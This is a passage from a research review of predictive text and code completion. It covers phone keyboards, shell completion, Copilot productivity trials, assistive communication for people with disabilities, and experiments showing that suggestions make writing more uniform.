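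In *Auto-Cucumber*, Alharbi and Stuerzlinger (2022) included a condition with no assistance, but they studied autocorrection. Twenty people copied 30 phrases with perfect autocorrection, autocorrection that failed 10 or 20 percent of the time, or no autocorrection. They rated their workload before starting and after every five phrases. Mental demand, physical demand and frustration differed between conditions, so such ratings can detect the effects of typing aids. With only five people in each condition, the effect sizes are uncertain. The result also doesn't carry over directly to suggestions, which people have to read and choose between.

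People may also like suggestions because they offer reassurance about spelling. Li and Feit report that some people use the list as a spelling reference. Someone unsure about "restaurant" might type "rest", see the full word, and then finish typing it. The eye tracker records this as a failed check, even though the person found the spelling. Some of the correct suggestions that people looked at but didn't pick may therefore have been useful.

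People also use suggestions to do more than finish words. Lehmann and colleagues identified eight strategies, including correcting errors and choosing the next word before typing any of it. According to Li and Feit's 2026 paper, some participants in that study deliberately typed names without capital letters and relied on the suggestions to add them. This saves a press of the shift key, which a measure based only on the letters left in a word would not count.

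Habit is harder to test. The high rate of failed checks could come from the satisfaction of seeing the right word appear, or from people overestimating how accurate the keyboard is. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling people how often their keyboard is right and seeing whether they check less.

### What copying leaves out

Several of these benefits are hard to detect in a transcription task. The sentence on the screen already shows how to spell every word, so participants don't need the list for spelling. They also have to divide their attention between this sentence, their own text and the keyboard, as Palin and colleagues note, whereas someone writing to a friend has no sentence to look back at.

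The sentences are also tidier than real messages. In the phrases Roy and colleagues used, 99.8 percent of characters were lower-case, so there were almost no capitals for suggestions to supply. Palin and colleagues drew on two collections, in which 0.8 percent and 2.2 percent of words were missing from a standard vocabulary. They cite a figure of more than 20 percent for Twitter. Nicknames and slang are hard for a keyboard to predict unless it has learned them from the user, so in this respect copying may make suggestions look better than they are.

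Researchers also tell participants to hurry. Roy and colleagues asked people to type as quickly and accurately as possible, and made them correct every error before moving on. Tom isn't in a hurry when he answers Maya, and may prefer a comfortable way of typing to a fast one. People may also pick suggestions less often outside experiments. Palin and colleagues cite a three-week field study in which 27 of 30 people used suggestions in their everyday typing, but for only about 1.6 percent of words on average.

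Unlike transcription tasks, composition tasks require participants to decide what to say. Vertanen and Kristensson (2014) developed a procedure for using composition tasks in typing research, with the experimenters or paid online workers judging the results. They found that composition can validly complement transcription. It can't easily replace transcription, because a slow composition may reflect a slow keyboard or a writer who stopped to think.

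The distinction between copying and composing text matters most for long suggestions. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people compose emails while GPT-2, an early large language model, suggested zero, one, three or six phrases at a time. Offering several phrases made writing less efficient but helped people come up with ideas, and non-native English speakers benefited more from having more suggestions. A transcription task would have shown only the loss of efficiency, since people copying text don't need ideas.

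Newer language models can predict better by using more context. *LowKeyEMG* (2025) describes a system that reads muscle signals so people can type with a small set of gestures. Its language model suggests words, and participants picked them significantly sooner when the model was also given more of the passage they were typing. By the third time they typed a phrase, they averaged 23.3 words per minute.

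Slow typing makes this a favourable case for suggestions. On an ordinary phone, people would still have to look at the list of suggestions even if the model were better, and Li and Feit's participants often typed a word themselves when it was already in the list.

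## Studies of completion in code editors and command shells

In shells and code editors, completion can save people from having to remember names as well as type them. A programmer may need a command named "xtraceroute.real", and no other spelling will work, whereas someone texting a friend rarely forgets the word "restaurant".

### Finishing a command

*An Introduction to Programmable Completion*, a guide to the Bash shell, shows how the Tab key narrows down a name. When the user types "xtra" and presses Tab, nine program names appear, including "xtrapinfo" and "xtrapstats". Typing "xtrac" leaves only "xtraceroute" and "xtraceroute.real". Bash fills in any letters that the remaining names share, so the user can get "xtraceroute.real" by typing "xtrac", pressing Tab, adding ".r" and pressing Tab again, which takes nine keystrokes instead of 16. As in TENEX, the user only has to remember how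 the name begins.

Programmers can write completion rules for particular commands. O'Reilly's *Programmable Completion* suggests one for "man", the command that opens manual pages, so that pressing Tab lists the sections of the manual. Users can discover options this way that they didn't know existed. But by default, as GNU explains, Bash treats whatever the rule produces as the full set of possible completions. If whoever wrote the rule forgot an option, users won't see it in the list and may conclude that it doesn't exist.

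Some shells, such as fish, also suggest commands from the user's history. Someone who types "ssh" may see the whole command they used yesterday to log in to a server, including the address and settings. With tab completion, they would have to rebuild it piece by piece. However, the history contains only what users have typed before, so it can help them recall commands but not learn new ones. A suggested command can also be out of date, and rerunning last week's command to delete backups might remove the wrong ones.

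The claims so far rest on reasoning about design. Direct evidence on shell completion is thin, and there seem to be no controlled trials of how much time or effort it saves. In *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization*, Schröder and Cito (2020) analysed more than 2.2 million aliases, the short names people define for longer commands. Their data show which commands people wanted to shorten, but not how often people use Tab completion or what they would do without it.

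### Choosing from a list in an editor

Suppose a programmer has a variable called "message" that holds some text. When they type "message" and a full stop, the editor lists the methods, or built-in operations, that work on text. The list might include "split", which divides the text into pieces, and "startswith", which checks how it begins. If "message" held a number, the list would be different. The programmer doesn't have to recall the exact name of a method or which kinds of object have it, and may come across a useful method they hadn't known about.

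In a 2023 survey, *Practitioners' Expectations on Code Completion*, more than 88 percent of programmers wanted completion to suggest the names of variables and functions and to recommend which library function to use. Only 62 percent wanted it to finish the current line, and 43 percent wanted it to predict the next line. One programmer explained that they start typing the next line immediately instead of waiting for a suggestion.

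Elkolei, AbedelKader and Ducasse (2026), in *Alternative UX Extensions and Their Trade-offs for Code Completion in Pharo*, describe several drawbacks of completion lists in the editor for the Pharo programming language. The editor matches only the exact letters typed so far, so a small typo can hide the right entry. Many names in a library begin with the same prefix, which the programmer has to type each time, and long menus are hard to scan. They argue for fixes such as tolerating typos and grouping entries, but did not test them on users.

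*All You Need Is Logs* (2022) reports a test in which 231 people used a list ranked by hand-written rules and 246 used a list ranked by a program that had learned from earlier users' choices. With the rules, 41.6 percent of completion sessions ended with the person typing out a name that was already on the list. With the learned ranking, 34.6 percent did. Better ranking evidently helps, but people still typed out names they could have picked, as Li and Feit's phone users did with words. The test compared only the two lists, so it can't show how much time either saved over having no list.

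### Code that the programmer has to check

A language model can suggest code that isn't on a predefined list. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, shows a suggestion in grey text at the cursor when the programmer pauses. The suggestion may finish the current line or supply a whole function, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it.

An editor's list contains only methods that exist, but a language model can suggest a function that doesn't exist, or code that runs but does the wrong thing. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes a programmer who wrote a comment asking for the position of the largest number in a table. Copilot suggested code that found the number itself. The programmer noticed, reworded the comment and accepted the next suggestion.

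In another study, Barke, James and Polikarpova's *Grounded Copilot* (2022), Copilot gave a participant code that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The participant didn't notice the mistake, spent a long time adding code to fix an unrelated problem, and never finished the task. Another participant said that bugs in generated code were harder to find because they didn't understand it as well as their own code.

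### Speeding up and exploring

Barke and colleagues watched 20 programmers use Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes each while the programmers described what they were doing. The researchers found two patterns of use, which they call acceleration and exploration.

In acceleration, the programmer already knows what to write and uses Copilot to write it faster. They glance at a suggestion for the function names or structure they expect. This is close to recognition in the strict sense, because they compare the suggestion with something already in mind. In exploration, the programmer doesn't know how to proceed. They often describe the goal in a comment or open a panel of up to ten suggestions, then read the code line by line, run it or look up the documentation. Tom is in the same position when he sees three suggested replies before he has thought of his own.

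The participants spent 249 minutes exploring and 105 accelerating. This ratio may not be typical, because the researchers designed some of the tasks around unfamiliar libraries. People who used the programming language professionally spent more of their time accelerating, as did those who had used Copilot before.

During acceleration, several participants felt compelled to read long suggestions and lost track of what they were about to write. Three had turned Copilot off before the study, partly because its suggestions distracted them. During exploration, though, participants were willing to accept long blocks and edit them. One took 40 lines because they were close enough to modify, and another said, "It's nice to have code to review instead of write". The best length for a suggestion therefore depends on how much the programmer has already worked out, which the tool can't detect directly.

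Exploration can also replace a search for documentation, but people may not learn as much from it as they think they need to. One participant used an unfamiliar library successfully with Copilot but felt they understood it no better than before. Some participants trusted a piece of code more if it appeared in several of the ten suggestions. This repetition is weak evidence that the code is correct, because all ten suggestions came from the same model, which could repeat a mistake.

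### How long checking takes

Mozannar and colleagues measured how long checking takes. They recorded 21 programmers working on short tasks with the August 2022 version of Copilot. Immediately afterwards, each programmer watched their own recording and labelled what they had been doing at each point.

Checking Copilot's suggestions took up 22.4 percent of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code took 14 percent. Checking and editing suggestions together took about a third. Eleven of the 21 participants had never used Copilot before, so experienced users might check faster.

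Programmers using Copilot often accepted a suggestion before checking it properly. Some wanted to see it with the editor's colour coding, which the grey preview lacked. Others wanted to see the next few lines, because a line can be impossible to judge if it calls a function that Copilot hasn't written yet. Programmers later edited 53 percent of the suggestions they had accepted before checking properly, compared with 18 percent of those they had checked first.

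Because people sometimes accept a suggestion first and check it later, the time between seeing and accepting it is a poor measure of how much time the suggestion takes up. For suggestions handled this way, that time averaged 3.3 seconds, or 15.2 seconds with the later checking included.

These suggestions averaged 76 characters. At a quarter of a second per key, as in the phone example, typing that much would take 19 seconds, so 15 seconds of checking would use up most of the time saved. But a programmer writing from scratch also has to work out what to type, which can take far longer than typing it. Whether completion saves time therefore depends largely on whether checking a suggestion is quicker than working out the code without one.

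Some people may check suggestions less than others do. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave programming students a tool that suggested one line at a time and occasionally suggested a wrong line deliberately, such as code that subtracted one from a counter when the student needed to add one. Among the 55 students in the analysis, those who accepted more suggestions with Tab also accepted more of the deliberately wrong ones, with a strong correlation of 0.73.

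Part of that correlation arises because accepting a planted line counts towards both rates. A student who accepts every suggestion and reviews the code later would also look careless by this measure. Accepting planted lines had only a weak negative correlation with how well students did on the task (−0.17), so some students may have corrected the errors later.

### Trials that isolate completion

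In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked 95 programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and gave only some of them Copilot, which at the time offered completion but no chat. The other programmers' times show how long the same work takes without Copilot, which observing only Copilot users can't show.

Mozannar and colleagues cite two less favourable results, one from Google's own test of an internal completion model and the other from a 24-person trial by Vaithilingam and colleagues. According to *ChatGPT in the classroom* (2024), that trial compared Copilot with IntelliSense, an ordinary completion list, so it tested what a language model adds to a list.

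Cui and colleagues ran larger field trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports a combined sample of 4,867 programmers. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) list an earlier version of the trial study as one of completion without chat.

Mozannar and colleagues assigned 243 people, mostly computer science students, to work with completion, chat or neither in their own trial. Participants had 35 minutes to solve as many short tasks as they could. The researchers tested several language models, and their main results combine the completion and chat groups that used the same family of models.

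| Trial or measurement | People | Result with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Vaithilingam and colleagues, 2022 | 24 | No significant difference in time; most people preferred Copilot |
| Google, 2022 | Not given | 6% less "coding iteration time" |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 95 | 55.8% less time on one task |
| Cui and colleagues, field trials | 4,867 | 26% average productivity gain, mostly among junior programmers |
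| Mozannar and colleagues, 2024 | 243 | From 10 seconds more to 78 seconds less per task, depending on the model; 400 seconds without help |

The 55.8 percent figure is the most famous result, but it is probably also the least typical. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, notes that it comes from a single short exercise run by GitHub's own researchers. A basic web server is also a standard program, and a language model's training data would have included many similar ones. The field trials are better evidence about everyday work because they were much larger and took place in people's own jobs.

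In the 2024 trial, only the saving of 78 seconds with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no group completed significantly more tasks than the people working alone. Mozannar and colleagues report that completion and chat led to broadly similar performance when they used the same model. They also found suggestive differences between tasks. People with help from a model spent 26.3 percent less time on manipulating data but 11.4 percent more on algorithm puzzles. This may be because suggestions mainly help with memory, since manipulating data often involves remembering the right library function, while a puzzle requires finding a method. The trial wasn't designed to test this explanation.

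The trials also measured different things. Of the 14 productivity studies in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), nine measured time, four counted commits (saved sets of changes to code) and one counted lines of code. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures related to productivity across the research on coding assistants. A programmer can write more lines without finishing sooner, so these results are hard to average into one figure for completion's effect on productivity.

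The models in the table are also old. Current models make fewer mistakes, which should save programmers time on corrections, but recent trials tend to test completion together with other tools. A Google trial with 96 programmers, described in *Echoes of AI* (2025), combined completion with chat and assisted pasting. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) reports that students took 34.9 percent less time with both completion and chat. In a trial cited in *One Developer Is All You Need*, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19 percent. None of these three studies isolates the effect of completion.

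### Company tests of completion

Companies can test completion on people doing their normal work, but they usually measure how people use it instead of how long the work takes. *Full Line Code Completion* (2024) describes a test by JetBrains, which makes code editors. Completion supplied 17 percent of the characters in Python code for people who had only the standard lists, and 22 percent for people who also had a language model that completed whole lines. This measure, like keystroke savings on a phone, leaves out the time spent reading suggestions.

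The acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that people accept, can be even more misleading. In the 2024 trial by Mozannar and colleagues, people accepted 5 percent of completions from the larger of two CodeLlama models and 9 percent from the smaller one, yet of the two, only the larger appeared to save time.

A company can also raise the acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) report that JetBrains editors displayed only 31 percent of the completions the language model generated, and that people accepted 31 percent of those. They tested a filter that hides suggestions people are likely to reject. In two groups of Java programmers, of 151 and 127 people, the filter raised the acceptance rate by a relative 46.5 percent and cut the rate at which people actively dismissed suggestions by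 36.7 percent. The share of code supplied by completion fell by 9.6 percent, although a drop of that size could be due to chance. The filter probably made completion less annoying, but the higher acceptance rate doesn't mean that completion supplied more of the code.

Newer tools also suggest changes away from the cursor. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft, gives the example of a programmer who starts renaming "fish" to "food" at the top of a file. The model finishes the word and proposes the same change further down and in a second file. This saves typing and can spare the programmer from remembering every place that needs changing.

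Microsoft tested versions of this system on randomly chosen users of its VS Code editor. Every group received suggestions, so the results show only which version people used more and dismissed less. When a single model replaced the previous pair of models, people dismissed about 12 percent more suggestions, and the amount of suggested code still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13 percent. Microsoft then changed how the editor requested and displayed suggestions. In a separate test with these changes, the loss of retained code was no longer statistically significant.

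When people ignored a suggestion shown in grey text, the editor sometimes showed it again as an edit. One of the changes prevented this, which reduced dismissals by 22.4 percent with no significant change in the number of suggestions people accepted.

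## Studies with people for whom typing, spelling or speaking is hard

On an ordinary phone, looking at suggestions often wastes time because typing a letter takes only about a quarter of a second. Someone who types with a head pointer or an eye tracker may need several seconds per letter, so suggestions are more likely to save them time.

By the break-even formula, a phone user who finds the right word in 40 percent of looks at the list saves time by looking only when a word has about seven or more keystrokes left. If a user with the same success rate takes 3.5 seconds to press a key, 3.5 seconds to select a word and one second to read the list, the break-even point falls to (3.5 + 1/0.4) / 3.5, or about 1.7 keystrokes, so looking saves time even when only two letters remain.

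Timing how fast people write also leaves out some of the benefit. People who find pressing keys painful or tiring may prefer to press fewer, even if they finish later. Suggestions can also show writers the correct spelling of a word they don't know how to spell.

### Two studies that disagreed

In the mid-1990s, Koester and Levine tested word prediction with people who had spinal cord injuries and people who had no impairment. Both groups typed with a stick attached to the head or a splint on the hand. Prediction made the people without impairments moderately faster and the people with injuries much slower, according to a summary by Trnka, McCaw and colleagues in *Word Prediction and Communication Rate in AAC*. AAC (augmentative and alternative communication) means the methods and devices people use when they can't rely on speech.

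Trnka and colleagues found a large gain in their own experiment. They asked 28 adults without impairments to copy transcribed phone conversations on a touchscreen. To imitate the pace of someone using a speech device, the screen ignored all input for 1.5 seconds after each key press. Each person tried three keyboards on different days. One had no prediction, a basic one listed words the person had used recently and then filled the list alphabetically from a dictionary, and an advanced one used an n-gram model.

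| Keyboard | Seconds per keystroke | Keystrokes saved | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 2.26 | none | 5.15 |
| Basic prediction | 2.59 | 19.8% | 5.62 |
| Advanced prediction | 2.95 | 52.1% | 8.17 |

With advanced prediction, each keystroke took 31 percent longer because people were reading the list, but they needed only 48 percent as many keystrokes. That works out to 63 percent of the original time (1.31 × 0.48). The reading added about 0.7 seconds per keystroke. For a phone user who normally takes 0.25 seconds, the same delay would almost quadruple the time per keystroke, so typing would take longer even with half as many keystrokes.

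People also found the advanced keyboard less tiring and less distracting than the basic one, even though they spent longer on each keystroke. They achieved 94 percent of the keystroke savings it offered, compared with 78 percent for the basic one. The test somewhat favoured the advanced keyboard because its model had been trained on other conversations from the same collection.

Trnka and colleagues suggest several reasons for the disagreement. Koester and Levine told participants when to look at the list, while Trnka and colleagues let theirs decide. The people with spinal cord injuries were already skilled at typing letter by letter, and prediction slowed them to the pace of the novices. Poor predictions can also cancel the benefit, as the basic keyboard's small gain shows.

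Pouplin, Roche and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of word prediction settings*, tested 45 people with spinal cord injuries in the neck and let them use the predictions however they liked. The 30 people with lower injuries, who generally keep more use of their arms, typed 69 characters per minute without prediction and 59.8 with it. The 15 with higher injuries sped up from 23.4 to 34.4. The faster typists therefore slowed down even though they could choose how to use the predictions.

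Starting speed probably explains much of the disagreement. Without prediction, the people in Trnka and colleagues' experiment typed about 26 characters per minute, close to the 23.4 of the group with higher injuries. With prediction, both groups typed about 50% faster. Koester and Levine's participants with injuries were the more practised letter typists, so prediction could slow them down more. A later study by Koester also found a slowdown, but it covered four people with lower injuries and two with higher ones and, as Pouplin and colleagues point out, didn't separate the two groups' results.

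Prediction quality mattered here too. The people with higher injuries gained almost nothing from software that listed words alphabetically and didn't learn new ones. But Pouplin and colleagues had added the words in the test texts to the better version's dictionary, so people would probably gain less from it when writing their own messages than they did in the test.

The participants were poor judges of their own speed. With the better version, those with lower injuries felt faster but were 13 percent slower. Those with higher injuries were 47 percent faster but didn't rate their speed significantly higher. Pouplin and colleagues advise therapists to time people instead of relying on their impressions. But speed isn't the only consideration, since the group that slowed down also made fewer errors, about 12 in ten minutes instead of 18.

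Practice doesn't seem to remove the slowdown. *Influence of training protocols on text input speed on a computer* (2019) describes a randomised trial of training for people with lower neck injuries. A blog post, *In-person training improves assistive technology outcomes*, appears to describe the same trial. It reports that after 30 days, people who had trained with a therapist typed 13.5 words per minute with prediction and 14.7 without it. In *Effect of a Dynamic Keyboard and Word Prediction Systems*, ten people with tetraplegia tried on-screen keyboards at home for a month, and prediction had no effect on their speed.

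### Spelling and finding the right words

Dyslexia makes both reading and spelling difficult. A list of suggestions can supply a spelling the writer doesn't know, but the writer has to read the list to find it. Ordinary completion also works only if the first letters are right, so a pupil who starts "knowledge" with an N may never see the word.

The evidence on pupils is more encouraging for spelling than for speed. *Word prediction supports writing when spelling and typing are a challenge*, a research review by Everway, which sells such software, finds the strongest evidence for better spelling, more legible text and some improvement in sentence quality. Effects on length and speed are mixed. Some studies found no significant difference in how much pupils wrote, and others suggest that pupils may write more slowly while they learn to use the tool. Because Everway has an interest in good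 results, its admission about speed is more persuasive than its praise. Everway also cautions that many of the findings that writing feels less discouraging come from the impressions of pupils and teachers.

Adults with dyslexia often need help with more than spelling. In *LaMPost* (Goodman, Buehler and colleagues, 2022), 19 of them wrote emails with a tool based on LaMDA, a Google language model. The tool could list an email's main ideas, suggest changes, or rewrite a passage to follow an instruction such as "more formal". Nine participants said predictive text such as Smart Compose already helped them find the words they wanted.

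Participants rated LaMPost 5.5 out of 7 for usefulness, and 12 finished an email within the 25 minutes allowed. Rewriting was the most popular of the three main features. One man who thought a sentence to his wife sounded unnatural asked for suggestions, and the tool offered "Rewrite this phrase to be more romantic", roughly what he had been trying to do. The study had no comparison group writing without the tool, and it measured people's opinions of their emails, not how well the emails worked.

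The rewriting feature could return up to 15 versions, and 12 people objected to the number of options in the tool. The designers had offered many versions partly to keep the writer in control, but each extra version is more work for someone who finds reading hard. Some rewrites also contained made-up details. One mentioned a "nice patio" that wasn't in the original, and the participant wondered whether he would catch the next mistake like it.

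Goodman and colleagues concluded that the language models of early 2022 weren't ready for this use. Current models are much better and should make things up less often, but they don't solve every problem the participants raised. The people who most need help with tone may be the least able to check it. One man said that professional, casual and romantic versions of the same statement would look the same to him, so he would accept whatever the system offered.

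People writing in a second language may have a similar problem. They may recognise a natural phrase they couldn't have produced, which could explain why seeing several suggestions helped non-native speakers more than native speakers in Buschek and colleagues' email experiment. A learner might know that "hope you feel better soon" is correct English, but not whether it sounds warm or merely polite to a friend who keeps cancelling dinner.

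### Typing initials instead of sentences

*Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2023) describes SpeakFaster, a system that lets people who can't speak and who type with their eyes enter only the first letter of each word. To write "hope you feel better soon", a user types "hyfbs". A language model then uses the initials and the conversation so far to suggest five sentences. If none is right, the user can spell out part of a word, or pick a sentence that is nearly right and replace the wrong word.

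One of the eye typists in the study took at least 3.5 seconds per keystroke on average, and 12.7 seconds to find and select the right sentence when copying. At those speeds, Tom would need almost 90 seconds to type the 25 characters in full, or about 30 seconds with the initials if his sentence was among the five.

The system sped up both eye typists who tested it, two men with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. The first copied lines of dialogue at 6.5 words per minute, compared with 4.1 on his usual keyboard, which also predicted words. When he composed his own replies, he averaged 6.4 instead of 4.4, though that difference could be due to chance. The second man averaged 10.4 words per minute over 27 phrases in test conversations, compared with 8.1 over six months of real conversations with relatives and caregivers, so his two figures are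 less directly comparable than the first man's.

Cai and colleagues also tested the system on 19 people typing on phones by hand. The participants saved far more keystrokes than with an ordinary keyboard but were no faster overall. They were about 13 percent faster when copying and 10 percent slower when composing, perhaps because they had to think of a reply while abbreviating it. For the phone users, the system added about 1.7 seconds of work per word and saved 1.4 seconds of typing, whereas for the first eye typist it added 5.2 seconds and saved 11.2.

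Users who type only the first letter of each word have to choose the sentence first, so the wording is largely their own. Other systems build a whole sentence from a few keywords, which takes less planning but leaves more of the wording to the model. Both kinds work better when the model has what the other person just said. In simulations by Cai and colleagues, initials alone were enough for about two thirds of replies when the model had the preceding conversation, and about half as many when it didn't. To provide that context in daily life, the device would have to listen to everyone who talks to its user.

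### Answering in time and sounding like oneself

People typically speak at 125 to 185 words per minute, while those who use speech devices manage about 12 to 18, according to figures cited in *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2024). Many eye typists are slower. At four words per minute, Tom needs nearly two minutes to write "No worries, hope you feel better soon", and by then Maya may be talking about something else.

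The delay affects jokes most. Weinberg, the lead author, uses a speech device and types quickly, but often finds that the moment for a joke has passed before he finishes typing it. He and his colleagues interviewed seven people who use such devices, then had five people try four interfaces that used AI to help them make funny remarks during a conversation. When timing was critical, the five were willing to give up some control over their words for speed. In earlier research, device users had been more reluctant, partly because they feared others would think they couldn't communicate or weren't making an effort. A test with five people in a controlled setting can't show how common either attitude is, but the same person could easily hold both. For example, they might want help with a quick joke but not with an apology.

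Slow typing also makes an imperfect suggestion harder to refuse. If the device suggests "No problem, get some rest!" and Tom would rather tease Maya about her cooking, he can send the suggestion in seconds or spend a minute or more typing the joke. In *It's Complicated*, Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) expect that people may accept longer predictions as they tire. They argue that researchers should record when someone accepts a "close-enough" suggestion and when they feel they have to edit it, because words per minute doesn't show whether the person meant the message or settled for it.

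*SocializeChat* (2025) tested a tool that suggests sentences based on a person's own memories and past conversations. Sixteen older Mandarin speakers with speech impairments used it for about 15 minutes each. Most felt that the suggestions matched their thoughts, and they chose without much hesitation. This result is ambiguous, because they may have recognised what they wanted to say or adopted a sentence they found agreeable.

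Several researchers worry that text suggestions will make users sound alike. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) warns that suggestions can reduce the expression of personal identity, especially for people who speak through a device. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) adds that keeping full control over one's wording often makes it hard to reply in time during a conversation. Training the model on the user's own words might help.

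In *I, Robot?* (2025), Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues describe how Weinberg trained a language model on the 19,764 messages from seven months of his own face-to-face conversations, then used its inline suggestions for three months. He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, usually taking everything offered. He averaged 41.7 words per minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, but speeds varied greatly, and he may have accepted suggestions mainly in messages that were easy to predict.

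The model's suggestions could sound like him. They completed sentences that mixed Spanish and English, and used Argentine slang when he met old classmates. They helped most when he was explaining his research. Once, a suggestion finished his sentence with a point he hadn't planned to make, and he accepted it because it was accurate. In a rush at the airport, he rejected all 130 suggestions. Some suggestions also mentioned his religious background in small talk where it didn't belong.

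Even before the model had suggested anything, he swore less and held back dark jokes because he knew the app was saving his messages to train it. When he wanted to complain to a friend about a neighbour, he went back to his old notes app. He and his colleagues also filtered out offensive messages before training, partly because he didn't trust the model to suggest such remarks only when they were appropriate. As a result, the model learned from messages that were more polite than his usual conversation with friends.

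Frisch and colleagues warn that listeners may wrongly believe the AI controls the message. Weinberg's friends often read his screen as he types, so they could see suggestions before he accepted or ignored them. One told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." But about 98 percent of his messages in those three months contained no accepted suggestion from the model.

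## Experiments on wording and opinions

Researchers test whether suggestions change what people write by setting writing tasks and comparing texts written with and without suggestions. Some then ask the writers for their opinions.

### Captions with fewer surprises

In *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content*, Arnold (2020) asked 109 people to each write specific, accurate captions for 12 photographs on a touchscreen keyboard. For four captions, the keyboard always showed three suggested words. For another four it showed none, and for the rest it showed suggestions only when its language model's confidence was fairly high.

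Arnold counted a word as predictable if the model would have put it among its three suggestions before the writer typed the first letter. This measure also works for captions written with the suggestions hidden, so it reflects which words people chose, not how often they tapped a suggestion.

| Suggestions | Words per caption | Predictable words | Unpredictable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 14.6 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
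| Always shown | 13.9 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Shown only when confident | 13.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 |

With suggestions always on, people used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 1.6). That word, one in 14, can be the one that gives the detail. One participant described a small station "by a baby blue building", while a caption with more predictable words had only "a quaint train station". An exploratory count suggested that people used fewer adjectives, especially colours, when they had suggestions.

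Arnold proposes two explanations. Someone about to type "green tennis court" may see "tennis" above the keys, tap it and leave out "green". Or someone who would have written "hitter" may see "man" and use that instead. Only the first makes captions shorter. In 69 percent of the captions people wrote without suggestions, there was at least one place where the keyboard would have offered a word too early in this way. Chances to skip a word were therefore common, though this doesn't show how often people took them.

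Saving effort can't be the whole explanation. People wrote their longest captions when they had to type every letter, which is when a short caption would have saved them the most work.

Roy and colleagues' copying experiment left open whether typing feels easier with suggestions. In Arnold's experiment, participants rated both mental and physical demand about one point lower on a seven-point scale when they had suggestions. They also left fewer typos and typed faster overall, although fast typists gained less speed. Suggestions would probably help less on an ordinary phone, because the experiment's keyboard had no autocorrection, people had to delete mistakes one letter at a time, and the model had learned from image captions, which made it unusually well suited to the task.

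### Reviews that take on a tone

Suggested phrases affect wording more than suggested single words do. Arnold found that people writing restaurant reviews used even fewer unexpected words when the keyboard offered phrases. They typed no faster overall, because reading the phrases took up the time they saved by accepting several words at once. They treated single words as predictions of what they were going to write, and phrases as ideas about what to write.

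Arnold found that an ordinary phrase-suggestion model tended to offer positive remarks, even after attempts to balance the reviews it had learned from. In another experiment, people wrote reviews while being offered phrases that Arnold had deliberately slanted. Their reviews contained more positive content when the phrases were positive and were more balanced when they were negative. People took on the tone of the suggestions only when they thought them relevant.

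Writers generally preferred the positive phrases. A company that chose the keyboard users said they liked best could therefore unintentionally choose one that makes reviews more positive.

### Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied a model that nobody had slanted on purpose. They recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each person wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth asked their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive inline suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The others wrote without help.

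The researchers measured how alike the texts were with a program that represents each text as a list of numbers and gives a higher score to pairs with similar content and wording. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. This is an effect size of d = 0.44, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Texts from the same country also became more alike (d = 0.26 for Indians and 0.33 for Americans).

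These results show that the two groups' writing became more similar, but not which group's writing changed. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared writers who had suggestions in one country with writers who had none in the other. Suggestions moved Indians' writing toward Americans' unaided writing (d = 0.22) more than they moved Americans' writing toward Indians' (d = 0.12), though the difference is modest. The tests also treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although each text appeared in dozens of pairs, so the results are less certain than their very small p-values suggest. There is stronger evidence that suggestions made people's writing more alike than that they made it more Western.

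Another test supports the finding about similarity. The researchers trained a program to guess whether an Indian or an American had written a text. It was right 90.6 percent of the time for texts written without suggestions and 83.5 percent for texts written with them. For the emails to the boss, which mention no national dishes or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. A program that always guessed the larger group would have been right about 55 percent of the time, which means the emails written with suggestions contained little to distinguish the two groups.

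Correcting grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, since suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries. Two Indian participants' texts about the festival of Diwali give a better idea of what happened. One, written without suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. The other, written with suggestions, described lights, sweets, new clothes and "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". The second text is accurate, but much of it would suit a festival almost anywhere.

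The effect on what people chose to write about is less clear. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food, and always Christmas for a festival. Three Indian participants with suggestions wrote about sushi, and none without suggestions did. But the share who chose Christmas hardly differed, at 5 of 36 with suggestions and 3 of 24 without. Most people kept typing until the model suggested something closer to what they had in mind. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity the model suggested.

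Suggestions cut the average completion time from 278 seconds to 180 for Indians and from 232 to 161 for Americans. The total time saved was statistically similar in the two countries, but Indians had to accept and correct more suggestions to achieve it. Agarwal and colleagues argue that Americans benefited more, because they gained more speed from each suggestion they accepted.

### A model that takes a side

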